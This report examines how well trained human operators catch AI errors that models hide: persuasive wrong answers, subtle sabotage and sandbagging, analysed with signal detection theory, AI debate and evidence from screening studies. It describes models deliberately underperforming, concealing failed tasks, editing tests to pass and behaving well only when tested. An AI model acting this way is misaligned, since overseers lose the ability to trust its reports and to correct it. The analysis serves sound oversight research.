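# What trained human operators can and cannot catch when AI models hide their errors

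## Operators, deployers and three kinds of hidden error

Human oversight of AI means having people monitor, check, correct or overrule what an AI system does. At an insurance company, for example, a claims handler reads a letter that a language model drafted, then sends or rewrites it. At a software firm, a programmer reviews code from an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps) before the code goes into the product.

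The operator is the person who reviews, approves or corrects the system's work. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, and usually did not build it. The developer is the organisation that trained the model. There may be another company between the deployer and the developer. For example, an insurer often buys its drafting tool from a software firm that rents the model from the developer.

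Many deployers depend heavily on human operators. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 domains. Of those systems, 74% relied primarily on human evaluation, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

Human review works well enough for visible errors, since most attentive people will notice a misspelt name or a program that crashes. A hidden error is one whose visible signs the model has removed, weakened or explained away, intentionally or not. It is much less clear how many hidden errors an operator can catch, and how much training helps.

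### What the operator sees and what the developer sees

What an operator can see depends first on the stage at which they review the work. One person approves a plan before the agent starts, another confirms a single payment, and another inspects the finished product. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value that the agent later passes to one of its tools. Often there is no separate reviewer. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe users who must judge whether each step is accurate and safe while also trying to get a job done. Such users click through so many permission requests that they stop reading them.

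Operators always have the model's output. With agents, they usually also have an action log, which lists the tools the agent used, the files it changed and the messages it sent. Some products also display reasoning text, which the model writes while it works towards an answer. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that the reasoning an agent gives does not always reflect what drove its actions. The reasoning text is also far too long to read carefully.

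The developer can also examine the model's internals, meaning the numerical weights and the activity inside the network as it produces an answer. It has the training data and the results of earlier tests, including those it never published.

| Evidence | Operator at the deployer | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Finished output | Yes | In its own tests; in live use only if the deployer's data reach it |
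| The case behind the output (customer file, patient, existing code) | Yes | Rarely |
| Action log | Usually, for agents | As for outputs |
| Reasoning text | Sometimes, in full or in summary | Yes |
| Model internals | No, unless the developer has published the weights | Yes |
| Training data | At most a description | Yes |
| Earlier test results | What the developer chooses or has to disclose | Yes |

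The claims handler has some advantages over the developer, including having the customer's file and being able to telephone the customer, which no one at the developer will do. But the handler can't use the file to answer questions about the model itself, such as whether it could have done better or whether it behaves differently elsewhere.

The EU's AI Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in its current form, narrows this gap a little. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, the "provider", the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must supply deployers with instructions that give the system's tested accuracy, the known circumstances that may lower it and, "when appropriate", information about the training data. The fuller technical documentation is for public authorities and the bodies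 that certify products, and the same articles give deployers no general right to it.

### Three kinds of hidden error

A persuasive wrong answer is an incorrect output presented so that a reviewer tends to approve it. Suppose the insurer's model drafts a courteous, well-organised letter that refuses a claim for water damage and cites a policy clause by number. The clause exists, but it concerns river flooding, and this customer had a burst pipe. The letter is fluent and includes a citation, and Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took either feature as a sign of accuracy.

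Subtle sabotage is deliberately harmful work that passes for ordinary work or an honest mistake. Suppose a model that manages a shop's orders enters a reorder level of 50 instead of the correct 500 because a shortage serves some goal it has acquired. A colleague who notices will see a dropped zero and fix it, because nothing in the spreadsheet shows the purpose that makes the entry sabotage.

Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's true ability, especially in tests. Factory workers have long done this when a manager with a stopwatch came to set their quota. A model might do the same on a test of its skill at finding security flaws, for example, and the people who read the low score would then allow it access that they would otherwise have refused. Sandbagging leaves the operator with the least evidence, because the refusal letter and the order sheet each contain a mistake that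 someone could point to, while nothing in a sandbagged test shows that the model could have done better. A low score may also be innocent, since a model scores low when testers do a poor job of elicitation, the prompting or extra training that brings out its full ability.

### Hiding with and without a goal

Sabotage and sandbagging are deliberate by definition, but ordinary training can produce persuasive wrong answers without any intent to mislead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and the developer uses the ratings to train the model to produce outputs that people rate highly. When raters mistake a well-written wrong answer for a right one, the training reinforces both the writing and the error.

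*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists limited attention, cognitive biases and flawed reasoning among the sources of systematic error in human ratings. It adds that the model may know more about the task than the raters do.

Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument from paid raters to operators at work. A tired operator approves quickly and accepts any explanation that reads smoothly. If the developer counts those approvals as successes and trains on them, the system drifts towards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next operator less careful. No one has to intend this result. It follows whenever approval doesn't mean that the work is correct and that someone has properly examined it. They describe this loop as a potential one in a position paper. There is some evidence for the separate links, but Mitchell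 and colleagues did not observe the whole cycle in a working system.

A model may also hide an error because discovery would interfere with something it is pursuing. Mitchell and colleagues raise this possibility for agents that can predict what an overseer is unlikely to inspect. They cite experiments in which agents concealed failing at a task, for instance by reporting unsupported results. It is hard to tell whether such concealment amounts to a goal, even with access to the model's internals.

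The operator may see exactly the same refusal letter whether the model cited the wrong clause out of a trained habit of sounding sure or in pursuit of a goal of its own. But the cause affects how well the model's past behavior predicts its future behavior. A habit left by training tends to recur under similar conditions, so the operator can learn something about next month's letters by carefully checking last month's. A model with a goal might err only where it predicts no check, and a model with evaluation awareness, meaning it can recognize that it is probably being tested, might behave well in every test.

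Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 9 June, first described a safeguard in its commercial model Claude Fable 5 that made answers less effective when users asked for help with developing frontier language models. This hidden underperformance was the developer's choice, not the model's. Fortune (2026) reported that the model's restrictions on cybersecurity and biology openly passed users to a less powerful model, while this one was "not visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After critics objected, the company made the safeguard visible, and Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quoted its apology on 11 June. People learned of the safeguard because Anthropic had disclosed it. A user who received a weakened answer would have had little reason to think it was not the model's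 best.

### Catch rate and false alarm rate

Two figures describe how well an operator detects errors. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the operator marks as wrong, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs marked as wrong. Neither means much alone, because an operator who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but also rejects every correct output. Some papers instead report the share of wrong outputs that the operator approves, which is one minus the catch rate. They call it a "false positive rate" because they treat approval as the positive verdict.

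Calculating either figure requires knowing which outputs were wrong. Researchers know this because they plant the errors themselves or train test models to misbehave. In ordinary use, a deployer knows only about the errors its operators caught and those that later caused trouble, and a well-hidden error may be in neither group.

Managers can learn little about what operators are missing from how confident or busy they seem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an agent that wrote code, some of which had silent defects (faults that raised no error message). They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their detection of defects varied substantially from task to task, but their confidence stayed about the same.

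The two rates also don't measure how much human oversight a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a result from READY, a method that does. Two systems differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy when they worked alone, but to reach the same 76% reliability target, one required 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

### Three things called training

A deployer that calls its operators trained may mean that they know the field. An experienced claims handler can work out what the letter should have said without help from the model. Such knowledge is narrow and fades. Mitchell and colleagues cite experienced programmers who relied too much on an agent when working in a programming language new to them, and they recommend that operators regularly do the underlying task without AI.

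Training may instead mean general AI literacy. Such a course teaches that language models invent facts and that fluent text can be false. It usually also covers automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence or to stop looking for such evidence. Staff can complete it in an afternoon without seeing any output from the system they will oversee.

Training may also mean practice at finding errors, in which operators judge outputs whose true state the instructor knows and learn after each one whether they were right. Daily reviewing gives plenty of practice but very little feedback, since nobody tells an operator about a hidden error that everyone missed. It also dulls attention because, as AISI notes, human auditors may see so few failures that it is difficult to stay alert for them. Deployers can supply the missing feedback by planting known errors among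 the real work. Mitchell and colleagues call these canaries, and suggest that a missed one should prompt a break, a change of duties or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring can turn into surveillance of staff.

These kinds of training would prepare a handler differently for the refusal letter. A handler who knows the policies will remember that the clause is about rivers. A handler fresh from an AI literacy course may remember that models make things up, but may not open the policy to check. One who has practised on this system's known errors might have learned to check its citations first. Evidence that one kind of training works is therefore not evidence that the others do.

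### What EU law requires

The AI Act's oversight rules cover high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit. A company cannot avoid the high-risk classification by having a person make the final decision. The Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026).

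Article 14 governs how providers design the system. People must be able to oversee it effectively while it is in use, and the provider must either build in the means for this or specify measures for the deployer to take. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
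- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

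Article 26 governs the deployer. It must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions, and suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. (The Act itself uses "operator" for organisations, providers and deployers among them, and calls the human reviewer a natural person.)

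Articles 14 and 26 do not bind anyone yet, because a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed their application without changing their wording. The package took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as CV sorting, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

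The Act's duty on AI literacy, in Article 4, already applies to all classes of AI system. Before the Omnibus softened it, providers and deployers had to ensure, to their best extent, "a sufficient level" of literacy among their staff. Now they must take measures to support its development, but are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level. Article 26 will require more than literacy, but it does not specify whether the necessary training is knowledge of the field, a general course or practice on known errors. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets the share of errors overseers must catch or requires anyone to measure how many they do catch.

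## What must be true for a reviewer to catch an error

An operator who reviews an AI system's output has to approve or flag it, usually without being certain which is right. Signal detection theory describes such decisions. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as whether a listener can tell a faint tone from background noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs from AI. An operator can catch more errors by getting better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones or by flagging more outputs overall, and the theory separates these two effects.

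### Sensitivity and the threshold

Suppose the claims handler privately scores each drafted letter by how wrong it seems. Wrong letters tend to score higher than correct ones, but the two groups overlap because some correct letters look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The handler flags every letter that scores above a threshold. The handler's sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations.

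Nobody can observe these scores directly. But if both groups follow bell curves of equal width, as the simple models described in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* assume, two observable rates are enough to calculate the distance:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(10%) is about −1.28. An operator with a d′ of 0 flags wrong and correct outputs at the same rate, which is no better than chance.

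The catch rate alone can't show why an operator's performance has changed. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) makes this point about research on tired observers. Catches fall both when an observer's threshold for reporting goes up and when their sensitivity drops, but false alarms fall in the first case and rise in the second. A deployer that tests its staff with planted errors therefore also has to count how many correct outputs they flag.

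### A thousand outputs, ten of them wrong

Suppose an operator catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct outputs. If 10 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the operator catches 8 errors and wrongly flags 99 correct outputs. The operator's d′, which measures how well they distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones, is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1.

Now suppose the model hides the same 10 errors, and the catch rate drops to 20% while the false alarm rate stays the same. The d′ is now −0.84 + 1.28, or about 0.4. The operator could catch 8 of the 10 again by lowering the threshold, but with so little sensitivity, the false alarm rate would rise to about 66%.

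| | d′ | Wrong outputs flagged, of 10 | Correct outputs flagged, of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible errors | 2.1 | 8 | 99 |
| Hidden errors, same threshold | 0.4 | 2 | 99 |
| Hidden errors, lower threshold | 0.4 | 8 | about 650 |

If each flagged output takes 20 minutes to investigate, the operator needs about 36 hours when errors are visible and about 220 when they are hidden. With hidden errors, only about one flag in 80 is a real error, hardly better than the one in 100 that the operator would find by investigating outputs at random.

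The best threshold depends on how common errors are, on d′ and on how bad each kind of mistake is, and *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives the formulas for calculating it. If correct decisions have no downside, flagging two thirds of the correct outputs in this example is the best policy only when a missed error is about 130 times as bad as a false alarm. That might be true for drug doses but is unlikely for most letters about water damage.

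Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well an operator catches errors. An operator who approved all 1,000 outputs unread would be right 99% of the time, while the one who catches 8 of the 10 visible errors is right about 90% of the time. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), even two people who perform equally well may be using quite different thresholds.

### Suspicion, knowledge and better evidence

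Telling operators that some of the outputs are wrong gives them no information about which ones. General suspicion adds the same amount to every letter's private score. More letters cross the threshold, but the distance between the two groups, and therefore d′, stays the same. Knowledge of insurance policies, by contrast, raises only the scores of letters that cite the wrong clause.

Research on misinformation gives some support to this distinction. The online game Bad News has players use the techniques of fake news so that they learn to recognise them. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes an earlier reanalysis in which the game, with two exceptions, made players more doubtful of all headlines but no better at telling true from false. One exception was a large study in India that had used different headlines before and after the game,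 so the later set may just have been easier. When the 2025 study varied which set came first among 150 Indian participants, neither sensitivity nor threshold changed significantly. Being deceived in person may work similarly. In *Selective observation following betrayal shapes the social inference landscape*, people whose partner had betrayed them wanted clearer signs of cooperation before they helped, but their sensitivity did not differ significantly.

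But a warning sometimes improves sensitivity. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, found that warning people about possible inaccuracies helped them detect a language model's inventions without significantly affecting how truthful they thought genuine content was. This may be because the warned readers examined details they would otherwise have skipped. If so, a warning helps only when the text contains some sign of the error, and a hidden error may leave none. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), by contrast, the more detailed labels changed what people thought of an AI that flattered them, but not how much they followed its advice.

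There is plenty of evidence that knowledge raises d′, but it is often only correlational. In *Prevalence of neuromyths among psychology students*, psychology students had a d′ of 0.99 when separating facts about the brain from myths, compared with 0.74 for trainee teachers. The two groups may have differed in more than what they had studied.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, varied the evidence experimentally, although their overseers were AI models, not people. Five models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, and whenever there was an error, one of the reviews exposed it. The overseers caught at least 99% of errors on average, however detailed the recommending model's account of its work was. But longer accounts made them more suspicious, and the most susceptible overseer's false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%. Labelling each review with the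 restaurant it described gave the overseers a way to check the account, and false alarms fell sharply. The experiment had no concealed errors, so it doesn't show whether a long account would help to conceal one.

### Waiting for one bad act

So far the errors have occurred at a steady rate of one in 100, but some behaviour may be much rarer. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 1 of every 500 tasks, and an operator who would recognise it at once reviews tasks chosen at random. The probability of seeing nothing wrong in n tasks is (499/500)^n, which falls to 5% only after about 1,500 tasks. An operator would learn very little from finding nothing in 200 tasks, since that happens 67% of the time with this agent.

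If the harmful act is hidden and the operator catches it only 20% of the time, each task has a 1 in 2,500 chance of producing a catch, and the operator must review about 7,500 tasks to have a 95% chance of at least one. At five minutes each, that is nearly four months of full-time work. About 15 harmful acts would occur in that time, and the operator would flag around three of them, along with some 750 innocent tasks if the false alarm rate is 10%. The catch rate may be lower in practice, because people tend to miss more of what they seldom encounter.

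The same calculation applies when a reviewer finds nothing. A perfect reviewer who finds no misbehavior in 1,500 tasks can be 95% confident that the agent misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 500. A reviewer who catches a fifth of misbehavior and also finds none can only rule out rates above about 1 in 100 with the same confidence.

### Three conditions

For d′ to be above zero, wrong outputs must differ from correct ones in something that the operator actually takes into account. This requires that:

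1. the evidence of the error is in view, or the operator can call it up;
2. the operator can judge that evidence at a cost the deployer can afford;
3. the operator looks.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also treats monitoring as signal detection and lists similar conditions. The relevant information must be available, and overseers must notice it and interpret it correctly. The paper adds that overseers then need the authority and practical means to intervene, because otherwise an error they catch still reaches the customer.

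All three conditions must hold for the same output, so the shares multiply. Suppose the evidence is available for 90% of wrong letters, the handler opens it for half of those, and then judges correctly 80% of the time. The handler would catch 36% of the wrong letters. Training that perfected the handler's judgement would raise this only to 45%, whereas getting the handler to open the evidence every time would double it to 72%. Before buying training, a deployer would therefore want to know which condition is failing.

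When a wrong answer is persuasive, the third condition is often the one that isn't met. The handler could catch the wrong flood clause by spending two minutes reading the policy on their own computer, but the polished letter makes checking seem unnecessary. Other persuasive answers also fail the second condition, such as a medical explanation that only a specialist could fault, given to a general practitioner. Looking harder doesn't help the practitioner much without specialist knowledge or a specialist's help.

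Subtle sabotage varies more in how easily a reviewer can catch it. Anyone who compares the reorder level of 50 with last month's 500 can easily spot the problem. In a large program, the reviewer has the files that contain the harmful line, but finding it could take longer than writing the program did. Sometimes, as with the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*, the evidence doesn't exist until someone runs the right test. An operator who mistakes sabotage for a slip will correct that one entry and keep trusting the model with the rest.

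Sandbagging can fail the first condition completely. Suppose a model that could solve 30 of 40 security problems deliberately solves only 12. Each of the 18 answers it got wrong on purpose might be exactly what an honest, weaker model would have written. If so, a reviewer who sees only the answers can't tell that the model could have done better. The scores of a sandbagging model and a weak one have the same distribution, so d′ is zero and the catch rate equals the false alarm rate at every threshold. A careless sandbagger might leave clues, such as failing easy questions after passing hard ones. Otherwise, auditors with access to the model, rather than the person marking the test, have to measure its ability another way, for instance through better elicitation.

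### When checking is cheaper than doing

The second condition, that judging the work takes a manageable amount of effort, is easy to meet when checking the work is easier than producing it. This is true of only some work. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given 600-digit number can be practically impossible, but a computer can check two proposed primes instantly by multiplying them. Running a program's tests takes seconds or minutes, however long the program took to write. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) credits much of recent AI progress to tasks with automatic checks of this kind. It also notes that AI systems trained in slightly misconfigured environments often edit the tests to make them pass. Passing a test is good evidence only if the model couldn't change the test, and the test covers only the cases that someone thought to include.

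A computer-checked proof goes further, because it covers every case. The author, human or AI, writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. The proof's length and persuasive style don't affect the check, so the program can replace the human reviewer for checking whether the conclusion follows.

A person still has to judge whether the proved statement is the one people wanted. Suppose a model proves that its sorting program always returns a list in the right order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that statement too, so the operator has to notice that the statement should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Reading one statement takes much less work than reading the whole proof, but nobody knows how to write a provable statement for "this letter treats the customer fairly".

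Some work can take about as much effort to check as to do. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a model that drafts legislation. Robert Moses, a New York official, gained enormous power through a few phrases in laws that he drafted and legislators passed without understanding. Knowledgeable lawyers would have to go through all of a model's draft before anyone could trust it.

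### Debate and the obfuscated argument

AI debate is one proposal for making such checks practical. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced it as a way to train models on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Two models argue about an answer, and a person decides which told the truth. Each model is meant to lead the judge to the weakest point in the other's argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large code change. The reviewing model objects that one function returns a wrong value, and the dispute narrows step by step until it concerns which version of a software library is in use. A person can settle that without understanding the rest of the code.

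*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that a judge needs to read only around 23 bits of a debate over a computation of about a million elementary logical steps. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find the flaw if there is one.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano showed how much depends on this assumption. They ran debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could often present an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both sides knew the conclusion was false, but neither knew which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments.

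Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a large number that is the product of two primes. A dishonest debater says that it has no prime factors below some value X and none above X, and therefore none at all. The honest debater knows that one of the first two claims must be false, but can't say which without information about the factors, which are extraordinarily hard to find. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest debater's proof must contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than proving that factors exist. But for all the physics questions they had been studying, they could construct obfuscated arguments that they couldn't tell from honest ones.

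Spot checks don't help much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one fatal flaw, a judge who checks 50 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding it. The other 95% of the time, the judge sees 50 correct steps, just as they would if the argument were sound.

One approach is to require the AI to write out its whole argument in steps that a human judge could check. An opponent then points to one bad step, and the judge checks only that step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes this approach and its main difficulty, which is that the human-readable argument may be far too long for even an AI to produce.

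In prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, one model (the prover) splits its claim into smaller ones, and its opponent (the estimator) states how probable each one is. The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. To win, the prover must show that one of those probabilities is off in a particular direction. If neither model knows where the flaw is, the prover can do no better than guess, so it gains no advantage from an obfuscated argument.

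To achieve this, the protocol accepts only "stable" arguments, whose conclusions don't flip when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly, so it rejects some honest arguments. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this. According to AISI's research agenda, the protocol has not yet been tested empirically.

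Li and colleagues illustrate stability with an example. Suppose a model reports that 66 of 99 published papers support a claim, and concludes that most do. If most don't, at least 17 of those 66 must be misreported, so a checker who picks one at random has about a one in four chance of finding a misreported one. Eleven picks give a better than 95% chance. But if the model reports that only 50 of the 99 support the claim, a single misreported paper would reverse the result, and the checker has to go through all 50. Under Li and colleagues' rules, a debater who relies on an argument this fragile loses. They also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better for this kind of problem if it treats human judgement as a black box, something it can consult but knows nothing about.

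Claims handlers don't have a pair of debating models, but they can use the distinction. Sampling a few cases is a reasonable way to check a report that two thirds of customers complained about late delivery, but a poor way to check a 40-step pension calculation, where one wrong step can make the total wrong. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions rest on arguments too large and too fragile to check by sampling.

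### What the theory assumes

Both worked examples depend on assumptions that hidden errors can easily violate. The formula for d′ assumes two bell curves of equal width. Suppose instead that a fifth of the hidden errors are obvious and the rest are indistinguishable from correct work. The catch rate could still be about 20%, but to raise it to 80%, the operator would have to flag three quarters of the correct outputs instead of two thirds.

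The 1-in-500 calculation holds only if every task carries the same, independent risk. If the agent misbehaves only when it handles refunds at the end of the month, a reviewer who checks 1,500 tasks from the first three weeks will not see the problem. The sample has to include the conditions in which the agent misbehaves, and the deployer may not know what those are.

Independence also matters for second opinions. If two operators each catch 20% of hidden errors independently, and the deployer investigates whatever either of them flags, together they catch 36%. But their false alarm rate also rises, from 10% to 19%, so d′ improves only from about 0.4 to 0.5. If the same fluent paragraph misleads both operators, the second catches almost nothing that the first missed.

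The theory also assumes that the signal stays the same while the operator learns to detect it. Unlike a faint tone, a model's errors can change in response to the reviewers, either because the developer trains the model on what reviewers approve or because the model has a goal and anticipates their checks. A d′ measured on last quarter's errors may then be too high for this quarter's, and one measured on planted errors may not apply to kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

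Debate theory does allow for an opponent who tries to win, but the guarantees differ in strength. In prover-estimator debate, the honest side has a winning reply to any dishonest strategy, but the reply may depend on that strategy, and the protection holds on average over many questions. Li and colleagues' protocol gives the honest side a single strategy that wins with high probability on each question, whatever the opponent does. Even this guarantee treats human judgement of the smallest claims as correct, so it does not protect against a model that has learned which small claims people reliably get wrong.

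## What training did for inspectors, peer reviewers and lie detectors

Only experiments can show whether training produces the improvements that theory identifies as necessary. Long before language models existed, researchers studied people who monitored automatic machinery, searched X-rays for rare dangers, checked manuscripts and code for mistakes, or tried to tell liars from honest people. Like AI operators, they had to decide whether to accept what was in front of them.

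### Watching a machine that seldom fails

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about chemical plants and similar industries, where a computer ran the process and a person stood by in case it failed. A firm installs such a computer because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The computer processes more information, and does so faster, than the person can follow, so the person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Even that is doubtful if the firm automated the decisions because human judgement wasn't good enough.

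Training could help only partly, because knowledge of a process develops through use and feedback. People who learn it in a classroom without practical exercises don't understand or remember much of it. Operators who once controlled a plant by hand lose their skill when they stop. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on skills that former manual workers had and the next generation would not. An insurer may be in the same position if its best reviewers are people who wrote refusal letters themselves for ten years before the drafting tool arrived.

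Simulators can give practice only with known faults, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies for unknown ones. The paper also describes something close to a hidden error, in which an automatic controller compensates for a developing fault so well that nobody sees the trend until it is out of control. Bainbridge's rule was that automatic systems "should fail obviously". Requiring staff to log the readings didn't ensure that they paid attention, since they could write down numbers without noticing what they were.

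Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments of the following decades and distinguished automation bias from complacency, which is checking the automation too little. Complacency appeared mainly when other tasks competed for people's attention. Both problems affected experts as well as novices, and automation bias also affected teams. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

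Training that let people see a system fail did change their behaviour. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people manage a simulated plant with an automatic aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others. Their complacency decreased but did not disappear. The experiment was small, but it suggests that seeing a system make mistakes is more useful than hours of seeing it work.

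Bainbridge also cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, probably for similar reasons. But in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) found that screeners in a laboratory kept up their performance for an hour, with or without breaks. In a four-month field study, screeners' catch rate fell over a session only when they had to inspect many images per minute.

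The tasks may explain the difference. A screener has to decide about every bag, while a plant operator may watch a steady dial all night. A claims handler who approves letters one at a time is more like the screener. Bainbridge's limit is more likely to apply to someone who supervises an agent that runs for hours, because that job is closer to the plant operator's.

### When the target is rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Habit may be part of the reason. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who nearly always answer "absent" can start to give that answer too quickly.

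People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target if it rarely appears. Players of a baggage-screening game looked for 78 prohibited items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 27% of these, compared with 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time. An operator who corrects small mistakes in a model's work every day might therefore still miss a kind of error that turns up once a year.

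Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the radiologists reported recognising a planted case. They missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12% of the cancers. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six.

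These radiologists had between 5 and 30 years' experience in breast imaging, so expertise didn't prevent the misses. At least some of the cancers they missed were visible. The usual explanation is that people raise their threshold for reporting a target when targets are rare, but the radiologists may also have searched less thoroughly in the clinic. False alarms fell from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic, which was not a statistically significant difference. If only the threshold had changed, the clinic rate should have been about 10%. Sensitivity (d′), by the simple formula, was about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic. These estimates are rough because there were only 50 healthy cases, and the two settings differed in other ways besides how common cancer was.

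The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped people detect more rare targets was adding occasional bursts of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback on their answers. It also increased false alarms, so at least some of the gain may have come from people being more willing to report a target.

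Feedback seems to affect whether people become more or less willing to call a doubtful item a target as real targets become rarer. In some experiments without feedback, they became more willing. So an AI operator who never hears about missed errors won't necessarily become more lenient, although the radiologists missed more cancers in a job where feedback is slow.

### False weapons in real luggage

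Airports routinely plant errors for screeners to catch. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, typically in 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it. The idea is older than airport security. Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who discussed similar suggestions for radar monitors and industrial inspectors in 1964.

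Airports hope the projections will keep screeners alert by showing them images of weapons more often and giving them feedback that the job otherwise lacks. Airports also use the projections to measure each screener's catch rate, and the European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

There is good evidence that the measurement works. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to get real prohibited items past the checkpoint. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. An earlier study by other researchers found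 a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another.

The scores overstated the screeners' performance, however. Screeners caught 79% of the items in covert tests but a larger share of the projections, some of which look artificial. The average projection score also rose over the four years. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become better at finding weapons or had come to recognise the airport's stock of images, of which it replaced at least 10% each year.

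About 100 projections per screener were enough to measure individual performance with a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for a first indication or for comparing groups. Decisions that affect someone's job call for at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.9 took between 357 and 728 projections per screener, depending on the half-year, and in the last half-year no screener had seen enough.

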